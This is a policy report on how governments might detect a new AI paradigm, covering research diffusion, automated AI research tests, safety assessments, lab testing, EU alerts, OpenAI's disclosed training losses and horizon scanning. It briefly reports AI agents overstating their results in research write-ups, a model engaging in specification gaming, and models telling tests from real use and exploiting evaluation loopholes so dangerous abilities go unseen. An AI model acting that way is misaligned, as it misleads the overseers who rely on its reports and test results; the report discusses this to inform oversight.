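Large developers watch the research literature closely. A university group published FlashAttention, a faster way of running part of the transformer, in May 2022, and Meta used part of it in its first Llama model nine months later. A new paradigm would take longer to adopt, because engineers might have to rebuild software and retrain staff. But large developers already have the data centres, so they would probably adopt a published discovery soon after it beat language models at something valuable.

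Ideas may move less freely from large developers to smaller ones. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that frontier companies may keep their innovations secret, which would slow smaller developers. A start-up could also keep its method secret. If it stopped publishing before the method looked impressive, large developers would have no published work to copy and governments would have none to monitor.

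Even if a frontier developer built the first dangerous system, other groups might soon be able to build one too. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found that, for models from 2023 to 2025, the compute needed to match an existing ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year, compared with an earlier estimate of about 3. If the first dangerous system cost $1 billion to train, a 16-fold annual fall would let somebody match it for about $4 million after two years, while a threefold fall would leave the price above $100 million. Some of the faster rate probably comes from distillation, which a new kind of system might not allow. Officials who detected a new paradigm at a frontier developer might therefore have only a year or two before many smaller groups could build it.

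### Who is working on alternatives now?

The best-funded alternatives in 2026 are world models, which learn to predict how a scene or situation will change. LeCun, who left Meta in late 2025, runs the most prominent effort through Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs in Paris. He considers language models a dead end, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). His preferred design, JEPA, predicts a simplified description of the missing parts of a scene, leaving out details such as exact pixel values. AMI has raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). In late May, researchers close to LeCun released papers that support the theory behind JEPA but show that current models are brittle.

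Others have different goals. *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (O'Brien, 2026) describes World Labs, the San Francisco company of computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, and Overworld, founded by Louis Castricato. Castricato left a doctorate at Brown University after eight years studying language models, a field he thinks has "passed the point of doing real fundamental LLM research". Odyssey, which simulates the physical world, raised €267 million from investors including Amazon and the investment arms of the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD (*Amazon backs AI start-up developing models to simulate physical world*, The Irish Times, 2026).

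Not all of these would count as a new paradigm. Training a familiar kind of network on vast amounts of video changes the data more than the method, and it still takes many chips. JEPA is a better candidate because it changes what the system learns to predict.

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, is closer to what Byrnes describes. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, argued together in 2025 that AI will have to learn mainly from its own experience because human data can improve it only up to a point. Silver has since founded Ineffable Intelligence in London, which reportedly sought about $1 billion from investors in early 2026. Sutton pursues related ideas at the University of Alberta and with Keen Technologies, a small company started by the games programmer John Carmack. A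 system that reached broad competence this way without first imitating people would be new.

A government can hardly overlook a company with a billion dollars and a famous founder, but it may have no idea how the work is going. Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by spring 2025 without offering a product. Begeek's *World models* (2026) reports that even partners and suppliers of world-model companies sometimes don't know exactly what the companies plan, apparently because early disclosure would help competitors. An AMI executive would say only that the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. The companies are more secretive about products than about science, since researchers around AMI still publish.

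Any official would think to look these people up. A small team of the kind Byrnes has in mind would not appear in the business pages, and the money now going to well-known scientists is weak evidence of how many such teams exist.

### Would automated research create more places to look?

AI systems that could invent new methods on their own would make this problem much harder, because anyone able to rent one could run a research laboratory. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked leading models to find a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The AI agents ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The best attempt, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human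 method's improvement, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated their results.

The target was a better way to train language models, so even a perfect score would have fallen well short of a new paradigm. Other tests in 2026 had similar results. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test that gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of compute. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' human authors rejected both results. The AI company Prime Intellect had several models work on a training problem without internet access and found large differences between the models, but no fundamentally new method. In November, five models missed the target on a set of 25 research challenges that gave them twelve hours and H100 chips, according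 to Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026).

There are signs, however, that models are getting better at AI research. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image-recognition network as fast as possible. Claude Fable added new ideas to a leading solution, while two earlier models mostly adjusted settings such as the length of training. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in late November that the abilities useful for AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure. A test from October may therefore understate what the best models can do.

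In June, Anthropic said that Claude could handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts and that people made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. Clark, who now works at Anthropic, wrote in the newsletter Import AI that there is still little evidence of AI producing paradigm-shifting insights. Byrnes goes further and expects people to find the next paradigm, with language models remaining useful tools much like the software libraries they already use.

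For now, human researchers' ideas may matter more than those AI comes up with. Many researchers have an unusual theory about learning and no staff to test it. An AI agent that can do all the engineering lets one of them run experiments that used to need a team, and small experiments can be enough for a discovery. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* gives the example of Muon, a rule for adjusting a network's connections. Muon came out of a public contest to train a small language model quickly, where it cut training time by 21% in October 2024. By the following July, the Chinese company Moonshot had used a modified version to train a model with a trillion adjustable values.

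Well before any AI invents a new paradigm, automated research could therefore increase the number of places where one might begin. It would also leave governments with less evidence of the work, since a researcher with agents needs to hire fewer people and raise less money. Researchers who rent a frontier developer's model leave a record of their work on that company's servers, although the company may have no reason to look at it and no duty to tell a government. Researchers who run an open model on their own machines leave no such record.

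## What would today's AI assessments and lab monitoring see?

Governments learn about AI mainly from expert assessments and from frontier developers, which let officials test some models before release. Both sources cover language models closely. Whether officials would learn about a different kind of system from them depends on what the assessors and testers set out to cover and how old their evidence is when officials read it.

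### What the published assessments cover

The broadest assessment is the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition (Bengio et al., 2026), and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The United Nations has since set up a scientific panel of 40 experts, whose preliminary report came out on 1 July (UN, 2026). Both groups mostly review other people's research. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own tests, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) summarises two years of them.

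| Publication | Subject | Main evidence | How recent | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | General-purpose AI | Published research | Before December 2025 | Yearly, with shorter updates |
| UN panel | Mainly general-purpose systems | Published research | Report released July 2026 | First full report in 2027, with briefs on single themes |
| AISI | Mainly language models | Its own tests of over 30 systems | Models released up to October 2025 | First public edition |

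The *International AI Safety Report* defines general-purpose AI by what it does, so a brain-like system that could do many kinds of task would qualify, even though the report describes today's general-purpose AI as based on deep learning. But a new method starts out on toy problems, and a system that solves only toy problems isn't general-purpose AI. It would meet the definition only once it was broadly capable, which in Byrnes's scenario is very late. The 2026 edition also concentrates on risks "at the frontier of AI capabilities", a narrower focus than the year before, and a method that does less than an ordinary chatbot is a long way from that frontier.

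Some contributors could recognise an alternative if asked to look for one. The senior advisers include Stuart Russell, who co-wrote AI's standard textbook, and Geoffrey Hinton. But the eighteen organisations that reviewed the draft for industry, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, include none of the start-ups looking for a replacement for language models. Some of those start-ups were too new to ask, but John Carmack's Keen Technologies has existed since 2022.

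Bengio and colleagues do allow for breakthroughs in algorithms, which are possible in the 2030 scenarios they take from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. They also advise monitoring the rate of algorithmic innovation and the appearance of qualitatively new capabilities. They track some new capabilities themselves, recording for example that leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions. Algorithmic innovation is harder to track, because researchers usually measure it by how much less compute a language model needs each year to reach the same score, and that measure would miss a method that isn't a language model. The report has no list of rival methods for readers to follow from one edition to the next.

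The UN panel has a wider scope. One of its seven subjects is the science of AI and where it is heading, while others cover education, human rights and culture. Its short, single-theme briefs would suit a survey of alternative paradigms. Bengio also co-chairs this panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa. Shared leadership should help the two assessments agree on the facts, but a method that Bengio's colleagues overlooked could easily be missing from both.

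Yearly publication also reduces warning time. The 2026 edition came out in February with evidence from before December. If the next one keeps to that timetable, news from just before the cut-off will reach readers after two months and news from just after it will take fourteen, for an average delay of eight months. In the invented example at the start, a government that recognised the new method at its first demonstration had six months to spare, so an average delay would make it two months late. A second publication halfway through the year, with the same two-month lag, would cut the average delay to five months and leave one month to spare. Officials could telephone the report's contributors before it comes out, but they would need a reason to do so.

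### Reasoning models as a test

The arrival of reasoning models was an easy test of today's AI assessments, because they were a change within the current paradigm and the world's best-known AI company announced them itself. OpenAI released an early version of o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, on 12 September 2024. That was early enough for the January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* to cover o1 and explain that using more compute for each answer could improve results.

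Writing of the report ended on 5 December. On 20 December OpenAI announced o3, which did far better than earlier models on some of the hardest tests of programming, scientific knowledge and abstract reasoning. Bengio added a chair's note about o3 before the report came out on 29 January, and admitted that many experts, including himself, had until recently thought one of these results was out of reach.

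Readers therefore learned about o3 within six weeks, but only because the chair could add a page after the deadline. Signs of the underlying methods had also been public for years. Google researchers showed in January 2022 that language models solve more problems when they write out intermediate steps. OpenAI published research on rewarding each correct step in May 2023, and that November Reuters reported rumours of a breakthrough in mathematical reasoning at the company. Outsiders knew about most of the methods but could not tell how well they would work together at scale.

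Bengio's team has since added shorter reports, called Key Updates, because a yearly publication could not keep up with changes that take months or even weeks. The first came out in October 2025, thirteen months after the reasoning model o1, and covered new capabilities and the reasoning methods behind many of them. The second, in November, covered safeguards.

Statistical confirmation took even longer. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of many tests into one score. The best score began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, according to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024). Epoch AI links the acceleration to the rise of reasoning models, in an analysis that includes models released as late as December 2025. Some delay is unavoidable because one very good model may be a fluke, and it takes several to establish a new trend.

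Epoch AI saw the acceleration in other measures but not in one based on WeirdML V2, a test of machine-learning programming. That test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers may not have been training models for such conditions. A government that relied on WeirdML alone would have missed the change. The other measures showed the acceleration but not its cause, because developers began using more compute per answer, more reinforcement learning and written-out reasoning within the same few months.

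### What government testers see

Testing agreements can let officials examine a model before its public release. AISI has been testing frontier models since November 2023. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), access to major new models before and after release. These arrangements are voluntary and cover finished or nearly finished models.

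The two institutes tested o1 together before its full release in December 2024 and found that it mostly performed close to the best earlier models, with a clear advantage on some cryptography problems in the cyber tests. That was a fair description of o1, but it gave little indication of how much the method would improve, and OpenAI announced o3 two days after the institutes published their results. A test score measures a system at the time of the test, but to judge a new method, officials also need to know how quickly its results improve as the developer spends more on it. The developer learns this first.

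AISI's past results are still a useful baseline. In late 2023, the best models almost never completed software tasks that would take a human expert at least an hour. By mid-2025, they succeeded over 40% of the time. The length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. If someone submitted a system for testing and it performed far above these trends, it would stand out, whatever its design. AISI warns against treating its report as a forecast and says the report may underestimate what models can do at their best.

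Underestimation would be a bigger problem with an unfamiliar system. To test a language model as an agent, engineers surround it with software that lets it use tools and keep track of a long task. AISI found that in late 2024 the best outside software of this kind raised the success rate on one programming test by almost 40% over a basic set-up. Engineers have spent years learning how to get the most out of language models, and nobody would have that practice with a new kind of system. Some existing tests would still work. A system that breaks into a practice computer network has shown a dangerous ability, however it learned to do it. But AISI's two sets of more than 280 open-ended questions on chemistry and biology would be useless for testing a system that doesn't read English.

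Testers can't always trust a result that suggests a system is safe. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. Investigators can at least look for signs of this in a language model's written reasoning, but a system that doesn't reason in words would leave no such record.

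Testers can sometimes evaluate models from companies that have not signed agreements. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models, which it could run because the Chinese company lets anyone download them. AISI estimated that the best open models trail the best closed ones by four to eight months. If that gap held for a new paradigm, a government that missed a development inside a closed laboratory would have a second chance to detect it once open models caught up, though by then anyone could use it. Testers would still have no access to the models of a start-up that has released nothing and signed no agreement.

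### Reporting duties and the EU's alerts

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models sold in Europe to keep technical documentation. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test it and report serious incidents. The law presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. If a frontier developer trained a new kind of system at today's scale, this rule could give officials early notice of it, whatever its architecture.

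The rule would do nothing about a system that needed little compute. Byrnes's hypothetical system would need about 2 × 10²² operations, which is a five-hundredth of the threshold and a fifth of the 10²³ that the Commission's guidelines use as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. The guidelines allow exceptions, so a small, very capable system could still count, but someone would first have to bring it to the Commission's attention.

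The EU's scientific panel of independent experts can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The Commission can then demand information from the developer and test the model. The alert system is the closest thing any government has to a purpose-built alarm, and it doesn't depend on how much compute the developer used.

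The alarm works only late in a paradigm's development. An alert must identify a particular model and give the Commission a contact at its developer, and the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models still in research and development before they reach the market. If a panel member read a paper describing a much more efficient way for machines to learn, there would be no model to report, and the member could only contact the AI Office as any member of the public could.

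American companies made voluntary commitments in the White House accord of 29 September 2026. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on one of them, an agreement to establish standards and best practices for safety. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An auditor might well notice if one of these companies changed its basic method, but would not see work at a university department or a young start-up.

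### Could frontier developers raise the alarm?

Even so, frontier developers may be best placed to observe work done elsewhere. They employ people who read the research literature for a living, and they have a commercial reason to try anything promising. They also have the chips to test whether a method improves with scale as the transformer did. A government would have to build its own laboratory to run such experiments, which would cost much more than asking the companies.

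The main obstacle is that a company gains nothing by informing officials. Suppose, for illustration, that each of six companies has an even chance of noticing an important outside method and a one-in-five chance of reporting it if it does. Each company then has a 10% chance of warning officials. If the companies act independently, the chance that at least one warns them is 47% (1 − 0.9⁶). If the chance of reporting rose to four in five, this would rise to 95%. So a government that wants to rely on companies for warnings should focus mainly on making them more willing to report.

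Real companies are less independent than that because they hire from the same universities, read the same papers and prefer methods that suit the data centres they have already built. All six could reject an idea for the same reason, such as that it works best on unusual hardware or that the first attempt to scale it up failed, and then none of them would have anything to report.

A company can cooperate with outside assessors and still withhold important evidence from the public. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could remove non-public information from the published report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could accelerate other developers. METR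 was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose whether they depended on what Anthropic had removed.

A government could receive such evidence in confidence, so officials might still see what was redacted. But the redactions suggest that a company would guard a description of a new way to build AI most closely, since few things would help a rival more. Seeing the removed evidence would not have settled every question, either. METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to put it together.

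Under the present agreements, officials also ask companies mainly about their own models. They could also ask which outside methods a company had tried in the past six months, how the results changed with scale, and which research groups it was trying to hire from. A company could answer without revealing how its own models work, though it might still be reluctant to alert a government, and perhaps a rival, to promising work that others had overlooked.

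### The losses OpenAI disclosed in November 2026

A recent disclosure shows how far outsiders' knowledge can lag behind a developer's. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's internal record of how well its models predict text (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the 13 models trained since GPT-3.5. OpenAI had measured all 13 on the same sample of its own computer code, which it had kept out of their training.

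The measure is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability *p* that the model gave to each correct token, averaged over all *n* tokens.

loss = −(1/*n*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

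If a model gave three correct tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%, its loss would be (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22)/3, or about 0.77. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and reports that a model at about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. On Raschka's definition, these losses mean that the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

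Cotra and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the data. From 2022 to early 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. After a break in February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. METR has since given a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). These figures describe the first stage of training at one company, not the pace of AI progress as a whole.

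### What outsiders knew beforehand

Outsiders already knew that OpenAI used this measure. Its GPT-4 technical report, published in March 2023, plotted the model's loss on code from the company's own codebase. According to Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for AI developers, the GPT-4.5 team later described loss as a core measure that it preferred to scores on particular tasks. But outsiders did not have the series of values for later models.

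They also had a rough idea of what had happened. gw (2026), a pseudonymous contributor to the forum LessWrong, points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI was widely known to have spent two years failing to scale up pre-training. Around March 2026 its president, Greg Brockman, described a new model, known internally as Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. According to gw, OpenAI fixed its training problems, applied the improvements it had been saving up, and then trained larger models on chips it already had. That would explain the sudden fall without any new paradigm.

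The values support part of gw's argument. Mowshowitz notes that pre-training changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The new trend therefore looks steep partly because the old one was nearly flat. GPT-4.5, a larger model from February 2025, also had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, which came out in 2026, so some of the year's progress took OpenAI back to a level it had already reached. But gw made the argument after seeing the graph, and matching rumours to a known result is much easier than predicting the result from them.

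Public tests of ability gave no clear warning. On 20 November, two days before the disclosure, Kinniment and colleagues published their evaluation of public models, which described rapid improvement. But Techkoll reports that neither the ECI nor METR's capability index shows a break in early 2026 to match the one in the losses. METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use the text they write while working on a problem. If that skill improved at a different pace from prediction, test scores could stay on trend while the loss fell faster.

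The break could also be partly a measurement error. The sample of code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph may be an artefact. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which would alter an average taken over tokens. But Mowshowitz doubts that the acceleration is an illusion. Anthropic's losses, published on 4 December, also seem to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, and the two companies' figures are not directly comparable.

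Before 22 November, a well-informed official could have known that OpenAI had solved a problem with pre-training and that its models were getting better quickly, but not how large the improvement was or that it dated from February. Those details matter for planning because OpenAI expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to that range would take about three years at the old rate but five or six months at the new one, far less than the 18-month response in the invented example. The second estimate relies on less than a year of data, but a government would want to know that such a short timeline was possible.

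OpenAI had the figures for up to nine months before it voluntarily published them and officials could read them. Pachocki writes that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this concern. He hopes that developers will agree on common limits for loss. Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling curves and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the disclosure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and noted that laboratories rarely share such data.

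### What the loss leaves out

A government that saw only pretraining loss would have missed the previous big change, the arrival of reasoning models. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, which happens after that loss is measured. A government that saw only public test scores, however, would have missed the acceleration in pretraining.

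To an analyst with both sets of figures, rising ability with a flat loss, as in 2024, would suggest that developers have found a source of progress outside pre-training. The figures wouldn't identify the source, but they would give an official a good reason to ask the company about it. Knowing the loss also does little to predict particular abilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

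Limits on loss could even make a new paradigm harder to detect. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that developers facing such a limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning or into finding better ways to train models. Some of that work would go into methods that loss doesn't measure.

Companies that don't build language models have no comparable figure to publish. For example, the errors that LeCun's JEPA makes in predicting a scene can't be compared with a language model's errors in predicting code. If AMI Labs published its training losses every week, outsiders could tell that its models were improving at their own task, but not how close they were to doing anything dangerous.

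## Can horizon scanning pick a breakthrough out of the research literature?

Researchers working on alternatives to language models often publish long before they have anything a government could test, so officials could look for a new paradigm in the research literature. This is one use of horizon scanning, the organised search for early signs of developments that may matter later. Anyone can download the papers, but it is much harder to pick out the one that will lead to a new paradigm from the others that look equally promising that month.

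### How a scan works

A scan has four stages: collecting, filtering, expert judgement and reporting. A team looking for new ways for machines to learn might collect papers, code releases, grant announcements and conference talks. It would then remove duplicates, group items about the same idea and drop anything irrelevant. The remaining items are weak signals, early and ambiguous signs of change that could also be noise. *Signals of Change, Summer 2026* (2026), a collection of such signals from the public agency Business Finland, warns that they may look random or insignificant at first. Experts then consider whether a new method would work on other problems and what would follow if it did. Finally, the team briefs officials.

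*Horizon scanning*, Schindler and Guadarrama Baena's guide for the European Environment Agency, uses a similar division into spotting, scanning, sense-making and communication. It gives thirteen pages to sense-making and two to communication, which is about right if the reader already has an audience that wants the results.

Teams can scan continuously, every few years or on request, according to *Models of Horizon Scanning* by Fraunhofer ISI, a German institute that studies innovation. Long intervals are poorly suited to AI. A government that scanned in early 2017 and again five years later would have first come across the transformer only months before ChatGPT came out.

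A government can also have a scanning programme without the third stage. Cuhls (2019) points out in *Horizon Scanning in Foresight* that scanning involves no debate or strategy, though people often treat it as the same thing as foresight. Software can scan unaided and supply information about new science. Fraunhofer ISI therefore considers it crucial to hand the findings over to people who assess them, and recommends a clear structure for coordinating scanners with the officials they serve.

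Many horizon scans already exist. The OECD's *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning* (2026) draws on 129 exercises from 2020 to 2025, run by bodies ranging from government units to international initiatives. Fraunhofer ISI's *Scan of scans*, which fed into the OECD's work, covers 64 publicly available scans. The OECD highlights technologies such as advanced materials, quantum technologies and bioengineering. A scan that broad will probably treat AI as a single field, without distinguishing one way of building it from another. The OECD also reports that early signals are hard to interpret and calls for robust standards and more international collaboration.

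*Using foresight to anticipate emerging critical risks* describes another OECD method, which collects signals from patents, crowd forecasts and generative AI. Experts then analyse the signals using structured exercises such as futures wheels, diagrams that trace the consequences of a change and then the consequences of those. Patents are a poor source for spotting AI breakthroughs because AI researchers often publish a method without patenting it. Patent offices also usually keep an application confidential for 18 months, which is as long as the whole government response took in the invented example at the start.

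### Which new paradigms have scans found?

The broadest recent British effort came from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI. Its April 2026 report covers 15 emerging approaches, including new network designs, training methods and hardware, according to Horton (2026), in *UK urged to broaden AI strategy beyond scaling race*. CETaS assessed how each might improve AI's performance, reliability, adaptability or originality. It expects future gains to come mainly from combining approaches, particularly in post-training, tool use and system design.

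If that is right, there are far more than 15 things to watch. Fifteen approaches can form 105 pairs and 455 groups of three, which makes 575 possibilities with the originals. Most combinations would be pointless, and many of the useful ones would only improve language models. But an official who checks each of the 15 approaches separately could miss two slow-moving ones that become powerful together.

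Jensen, Danks and colleagues, a group of American computer scientists, produced a shorter list after holding roundtables with AI experts in February and March 2025. Their paper, *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025), was written for the Computing Community Consortium, which promotes computing research. They looked for research programmes that had clear boundaries, a goal, a means of reaching it and a specific technical motive, and that were possible but not necessarily likely. Six met these criteria, though only some would be new paradigms in the sense used here.

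| Candidate | What would change | A new paradigm? |
|---|---|---|
| Neuro-symbolic AI | Neural networks work together with explicit logic and rules | Only if the symbolic part changes how the system learns |
| Neuromorphic AI | Chips imitate the physical structure of nerve tissue | Only if the chips bring a different way of learning |
| Embodied AI | Systems learn by acting in the physical world | Yes, if experience replaces most human data |
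| Multi-agent AI | Many specialised systems cooperate | No, if the agents are language models |
| Human-centred AI | Designers build in social understanding from the start | Not by itself, since it is mainly a goal |
| Quantum AI | Quantum computers help with search, optimisation or simulation | Possibly, but current machines are too small for many AI problems |

Neither list is a forecast, and Jensen and colleagues don't claim that theirs is complete. They think a paradigm shift is virtually inevitable at some point but may go in a direction nobody has foreseen. The appliedAI Institute's *AI Scenarios for Europe*, which looks 36 months ahead, lists architectures and training methods first among the drivers it monitors. Its two examples of new paradigms, nested learning and causal AI, are not among the six on the American list, so a government's watchlist would depend on whom it asked.

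Jensen and colleagues give three reasons why experts find successors hard to identify. First, the people who made the current paradigm succeed draw attention to its abilities, and its limitations become visible later. Second, researchers are busy using what already works. Third, a successor's advantages are "often only obvious in retrospect", once people can compare it with what came before. Horton reports a further, practical reason from CETaS. Engineers have optimised existing systems so heavily that newer approaches may look worse than they are. An expert comparing benchmark scores would then reject a good idea because nobody had yet spent years tuning it.

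Both groups also judged candidates largely by whether they might correct a known weakness of today's systems. This is a reasonable way to find useful research, but it favours work on problems people have already noticed. The transformer would have passed this test in 2017, but only as a better method of machine translation.

A government can still use such a list to decide which specialists to recruit and as a baseline for spotting changes from year to year. In 2026, CETaS proposed a standing assessment function, with staff from several disciplines, to monitor emerging paradigms for national security. The proposal suggests that Britain did not yet have an adequate one. CETaS also proposed secure channels for sharing information with frontier developers and shared access to unusual hardware for testing ideas.

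### Does British planning assume today's architecture?

The Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers and departments, has recognised for several years that a new paradigm is possible. *Future risks of frontier AI* (2025), which the office first wrote in October 2023, describes the architecture of leading systems as one type among many and predicts that new approaches to general systems will emerge. Some of the experts the office consulted thought more compute, data and money would be enough to reach human-level AI with the existing architecture. Others thought progress would need significant advances in architecture, algorithms and hardware.

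The paper also describes how little outsiders can see. They lack access to models under development, and they face rapid change, secrecy about training data, poor evaluation tools and disagreement among experts about how to measure progress. That disagreement would be worse for a new paradigm, because experts would have even less evidence about a system nobody had yet used than they have about language models.

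The Government Office for Science's longer report, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), identified 27 uncertainties and sorted them into five groups. Each group was given two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. The office removed the implausible ones and asked experts to vote on the remaining 13. A short section on changes in model architecture accepts that a new design could be an alternative way to speed up progress. But the report also assumes that the leading companies would quickly catch up with any important advance from the open-source community. This assumption may make monitoring look easier than it is, because it implies that officials who watched only those companies would soon see every important method.

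The office dated that report January 2024 but published it in April 2025, and reasoning models arrived in between. Fifteen months is a long delay for a document meant to help people prepare for surprises, although the main ideas had been public since 2023 in an outline of the scenarios.

In June 2026 the Government Office for Science replaced its earlier set of scenarios with *AI Scenarios 2030*. Architecture has no separate heading among the new report's eight uncertainties about capability, but it comes up elsewhere. In the Slow Burn scenario, progress slows after 2028, partly because of the limits of current architectures. Developers then look for designs that depend less on scale, and institutions may be "caught off guard" if developers find one in the 2030s. The office also thinks human-level AI might arrive well after 2030 if it needs a major change of paradigm.

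In both of the faster trajectories, by contrast, progress comes mainly from improving and scaling existing designs, and the fastest also includes automated AI research. A new paradigm therefore appears mainly as a reason for delay, followed by a possible surprise. Departments that planned only around these futures would be unprepared for a cheap new method that made AI advance faster in 2028. They could add that case by testing their plans against shocks, as the Government Office for Science suggests. One of its examples is a world in which the big technology companies fail to catch up with a rival.

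### Can software predict which topics will grow?

Expert lists depend on whom the organisers invite, so researchers have also tried to find emerging science statistically. In 2011 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began a programme called Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE), based on the hypothesis that an emerging technology leaves detectable traces in papers and patents. IARPA wanted software that could read their full text in English and at least two other languages, nominate emerging topics and show the evidence for each, which an analyst would need when briefing a minister.

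Dewey Murdick, who managed FUSE, later helped test a simpler approach based on bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, citations and authors. In *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research*, Klavans, Boyack and Murdick (2020) used citations to group papers into clusters, each representing a small research community. They combined several indicators into one score, used it to predict which clusters would grow exceptionally over the next three years, and checked hundreds of thousands of forecasts against what happened. In six of nine major fields of science, the forecasts beat the benchmarks IARPA had set for FUSE. Within computing, 10 of 11 disciplines met them.

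Rahkovsky and colleagues (2021) applied this kind of forecast to AI in *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth*. They compared six large public funders in the United States, Europe, China and Japan by how much of the AI research they supported fell in clusters likely to grow very fast. A government could run the same analysis every few months to see whether work on neuromorphic chips, for example, was about to grow rapidly.

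These results are good evidence that growth in publications is partly predictable, but such growth is a poor measure of importance. Papers multiply when a topic becomes fashionable or a funder announces a new programme, and expert systems would have scored well in the 1980s. In 2026 most of the fastest-growing AI clusters are probably about language models. An analyst would have to remove those, and could easily remove the new paradigm with them if its inventors had described it as an improvement to existing models.

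A single new paper also can't form a cluster. No one has cited it yet, so the software can group it with other papers only by the older work it cites. The transformer paper cited work on translation and on earlier network designs, so the software would have put it in a cluster on one of those subjects. Officials might have learned nothing about the paper's importance even from a correct forecast for that cluster.

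Another approach predicts which ideas researchers will combine. In *Forecasting the future of artificial intelligence with machine learning-based link prediction*, Krenn and colleagues (2023) extracted over 64,000 concepts from more than 143,000 AI papers. They built a network by connecting two concepts whenever a paper mentioned both in its title or abstract. They then compared ten methods for predicting, from the network in one year, which unconnected pairs would be connected a few years later. The strongest relied on hand-chosen features of the network, such as how many neighbours two concepts shared, rather than leaving everything to a learning program.

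The best methods scored above 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.9 means that, given one pair of concepts that later became connected and one that did not, the method ranks the first pair higher 90% of the time. But 64,000 concepts form about 2 billion pairs, so a tool that flagged only the top 1% would still give officials about 20 million to consider.

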